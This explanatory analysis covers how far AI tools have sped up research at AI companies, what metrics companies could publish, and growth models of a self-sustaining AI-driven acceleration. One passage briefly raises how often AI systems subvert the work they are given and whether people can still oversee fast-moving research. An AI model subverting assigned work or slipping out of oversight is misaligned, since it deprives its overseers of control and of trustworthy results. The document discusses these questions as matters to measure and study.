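| Speed of AI progress, including the part that comes from bigger training runs | 2.9 |
| The same, relative to a period when uplift was already 1.5 | 2.5 |
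| The same, averaged over three polls that gave 4, 6 and 12 | 1.9 |

The second row uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour. The third assumes that about 65% of progress comes from better algorithms, as Redwood Research's figures for an uplift of 4 imply. The fourth adjusts for the two figures' different baselines, using a guess that staff already had an uplift of 1.5 before October 2025. The last row adjusts for timing, because the index measures a whole year of progress and staff reported an uplift of 12 only at the end of that year.

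The table ends exactly on METR's estimate by coincidence. Greenblatt's range for the exponent runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and the third row would be 1.7 with an exponent of 0.3 and 4.1 with an exponent of 0.7. The calculation shows only that a gap between 12 and 1.9 is not by itself a sign that the staff were exaggerating.

The staff may well have misjudged their productivity. The part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI would require an uplift of about 3.8 with an exponent of 0.7, 5.4 with 0.55 and 22 with 0.3. The published figures are therefore consistent with staff having overestimated their productivity threefold or underestimated it by almost half. Better polls would narrow this range only if combined with a better estimate of how strongly research depends on compute.

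Kwa's method gives one reason to favour the lower values. With half the time spent on coding and σ at 1, uplift is the square root of the product of two factors, the increase in code output and the increase in all other work. An uplift of 12 requires a product of 144, so if code output had reached 20 times its old level by October, a researcher's other work would have had to become about seven times faster. Nothing that Anthropic or OpenAI has published about planning, discussion or deciding what to trust suggests a gain of that size.

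The calculation also leaves out what is lost when work passes between colleagues. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its employees now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. A researcher who writes five changes a day and gets two of them reviewed might honestly report a large gain that doesn't benefit the company. To help with review, an AI now reads every proposed change at Anthropic. When the company tested it on past incidents on its website, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, which is useful but still leaves much of the work to people. Anthropic gives no figures for how long changes wait, so how much these queues slow research is unknown.

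On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while computing power for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. (These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total.) Researchers evidently had other uses for the machines ready within days, as one would expect if compute is scarce and they have more experiments in mind than they can run. The figures don't measure how much the substitute experiments were worth.

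### What companies would have to publish

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI research and what effects this has. One is how researchers divide their time. This would be the most useful single addition to the public record, because Kwa's calculation converts it into an estimate of σ. The estimate is about 0.5 if researchers at Anthropic now spend 17% of their time on coding, 1 if they spend half, and 2 if they spend 83%. A company would have to say whether coding includes directing agents and reading their code, and apply the same definition to the years before AI.

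Another proposed metric is the share of R&D spending that goes to capital instead of labour. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing researchers or that each researcher is running bigger experiments, and these have opposite implications for how much speeding up labour can help. The metric would be much more informative if companies separated the compute that runs their agents from the compute that runs their experiments. Spending on agents is no longer small, since the median researcher at OpenAI uses $600 worth a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year.

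Companies could fill other gaps with little effort. To measure wordiness, a company could take samples of old and new code, have an AI cut every line it can without changing what the code does, and compare how much of each is left. To show whether review is a bottleneck, it could publish how long changes wait for review. It could also improve its staff surveys by asking about the value of people's work and by asking the same teams the same questions every few months.

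Anthropic already has much of this. METR says it saw, among other things, lines of code for some research teams, spending on agents over time, compute by type of training and self-reported uplift by team. McCandlish's argument against helping competitors applies far more to records of how Anthropic made its training more efficient, which are trade secrets with obvious uses, than to records of how its researchers spend their time. A competitor would learn very little from knowing that they spend, say, 30% of it on code.

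Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, whether people can still oversee research as it accelerates, and how often AI systems subvert the work they are given. An index built from benchmark scores doesn't measure any of these. If models improve twice as fast, researchers have half as much time to study each one, so they will learn less about it unless safety research has sped up as well. Neither company has published a measure of whether it has.

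## From task speedups to forecasts of AI progress

Forecasting AI progress requires more than knowing how productive researchers are today, because AI keeps taking over more of their tasks and better AI speeds up the research that improves it. Forecasters use growth models to track both changes. They disagree mostly about how much the tasks that people still do will slow the rest of the research, and how soon AI will take over those tasks.

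### The last tasks

In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy in which machines take over a growing share of tasks. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, growth comes to depend on the tasks that improve slowest, until machines take over those as well. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti note that growth can still explode in this model, but only if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

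*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same approach to AI research. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, measured by the time they would take people. Let L be the number of human researchers and X the amount of AI labour, counted in researcher-equivalents. If the company divides both among tasks in the best way, research effort is

R = [α^(1/σ)·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

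This holds as long as AI labour is plentiful enough that people don't need to help with the automated tasks. Otherwise, effort is L + X. The table shows research effort at σ = 0.5, with the human researchers counted as 1.

| AI labour | 90% of tasks automated | 99% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 55 | 101 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 926 | 1,001 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 5,050 | 10,001 |
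| 1,000,000 | 100 | 9,903 | 1,000,001 |

When AI labour is ten times human labour, automating the last tenth of tasks makes no difference, because people can easily keep up with those tasks. When AI labour is a million times human labour, going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies research effort by about 100, and going from 99% to 100% multiplies it by about 100 again. The lower rows are probably the relevant ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company could use its computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

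Research effort can't exceed L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), however much AI labour there is. This is the earlier limit for infinitely fast coding, with α in place of coding's time share.

The idea production function turns research effort into progress. If A is the level of AI technology,

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β),

where δ is a constant, λ allows for duplicated work, and a β above 0 means that ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ·R^λ/A^β.

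Suppose that λ and β are both 1 and AI labour is unlimited, but AI can never do more than 90% of tasks. Progress is then 100 times faster at first. It slows as ideas get harder to find, and returns to its original pace once the technology is 100 times better. If the limit is 99% instead, progress is 10,000 times faster at first and returns to its original pace once the technology is 10,000 times better. So tasks that AI can never do would eventually end the speedup, but perhaps only after enormous progress.

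### Returns to research effort

If AI can do every task, research effort has no such ceiling. When effort is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Forecasters call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. When r is above 1, each doubling of research effort improves AI enough to more than double research effort again.

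Most estimates of r are close enough to 1 to leave the outcome open. *Efficiency vs Capability* compares several, including 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Of these, only the estimate for language models has an interval entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21).

Chan and colleagues calculate what such values would mean after full automation if nothing else limited progress. They average estimates from three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress ends up more than ten times faster than at the start. With r at exactly 1, nine doublings would take 40 months. With the chess estimate and the same β, they would take nearly six years, and progress would be slowing.

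The estimates could be too high or too low. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains credited to research may have depended on that growth. But most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also use rough measures of research effort, such as the number of people publishing in a field.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti expect growth to stay slow for decades because of the tasks that people still do. They call complementary tasks weak links. In their model of the US economy, firms use labour or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper, and spend part of their output on research. New ideas improve the machines, which leads to more automation, more output and more ideas.

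They estimate from historical evidence that US private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but the remaining tasks would have held output back.

In the March 2026 version, σ is 0.3 and people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year. Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people if AI continues the past pattern of automation in private business, and 9.5 points faster if the whole economy automates like the computer sector. In the first case, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. In the second case, growth approaches 10% in 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

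These numbers are still changing. Jones and Tonetti's January draft put the income gain in 2060 at 19%. In newer simulations, which Jones presented in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the gain is about 15%, and growth in the fast case is higher, at 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper that lowers σ to 0.2.

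Jones and Tonetti also give a rough test of whether growth eventually explodes in the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Let x be the rate at which that share shrinks each year. Growth explodes if

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

is greater than 1, where 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people's own work and 3% is the initial growth of output. Varying σ gives:

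| σ | Φ if x = 1.7% (past pattern) | Φ if x = 4% (computer sector) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

In the slow case, Φ passes 1 at a σ of about 0.32, so a small error in σ would change the long-run prediction. In the fast case, growth explodes even at σ = 0. The rate of automation therefore matters at least as much as how easily tasks substitute for each other, and it is the least certain input. Jones and Tonetti estimated that rate by asking ChatGPT when firms automated each task on a long list. If the true rate were half as high, the estimated gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

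Φ also doesn't determine when an explosion happens. Even at a Φ of about 2, the explosion takes roughly 40 years. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth in the slow case follows almost the same path as under full automation for the first 75 years, but eventually falls to 0.5% a year. Economic data from the next few decades might not show which of these futures is coming.

Bayesian Investor's main objection is that the remaining weak links will soon no longer be human labour, after which σ between human and automated tasks won't matter. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The evidence is mostly rapid improvement on AI benchmarks, which supports forecasts about writing code much better than forecasts about physical work such as rewiring old buildings.

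AI research needs little physical work, so it depends much less on when robots arrive. Jones thinks growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. This could happen in AI research long before the economy as a whole.

### Feedback between software and hardware

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider several technologies that improve each other. Better AI software can help design chips, better chips can run more AI researchers, and higher output can pay for more of both. Growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

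With two technologies, the condition is easy to state. Suppose that 1% better software raises the speed at which software improves by a%, and 1% better hardware does the same for hardware by d%. Suppose also that better software speeds up hardware by c% and better hardware speeds up software by b%. If a and d are both below 1, neither technology can sustain an acceleration alone. Together they can if

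b·c > (1 − a)·(1 − d).

For example, let a be 0.8 and d be 0.5, and let each cross-effect be 0.4. The left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.10, so progress accelerates. If bottlenecks halve both cross-effects, the left side falls to 0.04 and the acceleration dies out. (With more technologies, Cunningham and colleagues explain, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects exceeds 1.)

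In Davidson and colleagues' model, using historical estimates of returns to research, growth explodes if AI automates only 13% of tasks in every sector. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research counts for about ten times as much as automating one in producing final goods, because returns to hardware research have historically diminished much less severely.

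The 13% figure is calculated with σ = 1, a very favourable assumption that rules out bottlenecks. At σ = 0.5, automating 13% of research tasks could raise research effort by at most 32%, even with unlimited AI labour. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter and would make each additional AI worker less useful. They show that AI can offset this by taking over new tasks fast enough, and that growth may then still explode.

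Davidson and colleagues' view is closer to Jones and Tonetti's than the headline numbers suggest. Both papers find that bottlenecks weaken the feedback and that fast enough automation overcomes them. Davidson and colleagues mainly establish what is possible, and they say that an explosion could take many decades if the feedback is only just strong enough. In one rough calculation that leaves out bottlenecks, full automation of software and a little automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will hold back the rest.

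### How fast is fast enough?

*Efficiency vs Capability* gives a testable condition. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, and AI has progressed fairly steadily. To speed up progress with staff and computing power fixed, AI has to provide at least as much growth in research effort as the extra staff did. The supply of AI labour from the same chips and the ceiling set by tasks that only people can do therefore both need to grow at least 2.4-fold a year.

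The paper estimates that AI labour per chip grows about 2.5-fold a year (range 1.5 to 7.5), just above the rate needed. For the ceiling to rise 2.4-fold a year, the human-only share has to shrink by a factor of 2.4^(1−σ) a year, because the ceiling equals that share to the power −1/(1 − σ).

| σ | Required yearly fall in the human-only share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.8-fold |
| 0.61 | 1.4-fold |
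| 0.83 | 1.2-fold |

The paper's central estimate is that the remaining work falls 3.2-fold each year, which is enough at every σ in the table. The estimate is based on METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of 96 benchmark tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. The paper attributes 46% of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more computing power, which it holds fixed.

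Task length is a doubtful way to measure automation in a real company. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than a certain length and none that is longer. Deciding what a result means may take a person ten minutes and still be harder for AI than coding that would take a person a week.

A more direct figure comes from Anthropic, where the share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. The remaining share fell from 99% to 74%, and at that rate it would halve each year. That is fast enough if σ is above about 0.2. But if only 46% of the change came from better software, as the paper assumes for task length, the remaining share would fall about 1.4-fold a year, which is borderline at σ = 0.61. Five months is also a short period, and AI probably took over the easiest tasks first.

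In the paper's simulations, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. Learning the exact value of σ would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether they hold, while learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45%. σ matters so little here because the supply of AI labour is usually the tighter limit. However, the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it doesn't address whether labour can make up for scarce compute.

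### GATE and the AI Futures Project

The value of 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy. GATE represents complementarity directly through σ, with a range up to 0.83.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability*, the 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, measures research in a single unit, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such a model doesn't distinguish between more AI labour and AI that can do new tasks. In the task model, by contrast, only AI that can do new tasks raises the ceiling.

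How much the choice of σ matters depends on how much AI labour there is. The next table applies the formula for research effort to a company that has automated 90% of its research tasks.

| σ | Effort if AI labour is 100 times human labour | Effort if AI labour is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 68 | 367 |
| 0.83 | 82 | about 760,000 |

Raising σ from GATE's central value to the top of its range increases effort by only a fifth when AI labour is 100 times human labour, but about 2,000-fold when AI labour is unlimited. A forecast for the next year or two may therefore hardly depend on σ within GATE's range, while a forecast of how far an intelligence explosion could go depends on it heavily. Lowering σ from 0.61 to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 matters much sooner, cutting effort by more than half in the first column.

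### What one more point of capability is worth

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a σ. They ask how strongly the whole loop feeds back on itself, whatever the tasks inside it look like. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. The condition is that the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

- how much algorithmic efficiency improves with research effort
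- how much AI capability improves with algorithmic efficiency
- how much research effort increases with AI capability.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Bottlenecks of all kinds, including tasks that AI can't do, make the third elasticity smaller.

For the first, they use a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To sustain the acceleration, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort for each point.

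They then estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a doubling every 8 points, or about 9% per point. Even this is probably too high. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a fourfold gain in productivity would mean only about 5% more effort per point.

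The twelvefold gain staff reported in October raises the estimate, but probably not to 15% over the whole period. Twelvefold is about 3.6 doublings, which would meet the threshold only if capability had risen by at most 16 points since February 2025. Opus 4.8 had already gained that much, and the internal model staff were using in October was presumably better.

The latest doubling, however, came only a few months after staff had reported a sixfold gain. Taking the polls at face value, each point of model improvement was worth more than 15% if the models improved by less than 4.5 points in between. After allowing for computing power with the same exponent, the improvement would have to be less than 2.5 points. METR gives such polls very little weight, so they can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are probably getting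 close to it.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of that rate that differ widely.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, frontier models) | 18% |
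| 3-fold (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all of training, newer estimate) | 7% |

If the tenfold figure is right, the threshold is 7% and the original estimate of 9% already exceeds it. But research effort may also have recently grown more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Counting those agents as research effort would raise the threshold, because the same progress would have taken more effort. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill describe the calibration as very loose and as a first draft, which seems right.

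Feedback can also speed up progress a lot without reaching the threshold. If capability has to rise 8 points to double research effort, and doubling effort raises capability by only 4.5 points, each increase in capability leads to another about 56% as large. Together, these increases add up to about 2.3 times the original one. In the long run, algorithms would improve 2.3 times as fast as growth in staff and computing power alone would allow. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic therefore doesn't prove that progress would keep speeding up if staff and computing power stopped growing.

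An acceleration that is self-sustaining at first may not last, because AI helps with some parts of model training more than others. By Amdahl's law, if training consists of two processes that use equal computing power, making one 100 times as efficient makes training as a whole only 1.98 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts, stalling until AI also starts to improve the other process.

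They also think that an acceleration may stay confined to work whose results are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. AI could then become very good at improving its own algorithms while getting better only slowly at less well-defined work. To keep the loop going, AI has to improve only at the abilities used in AI research.
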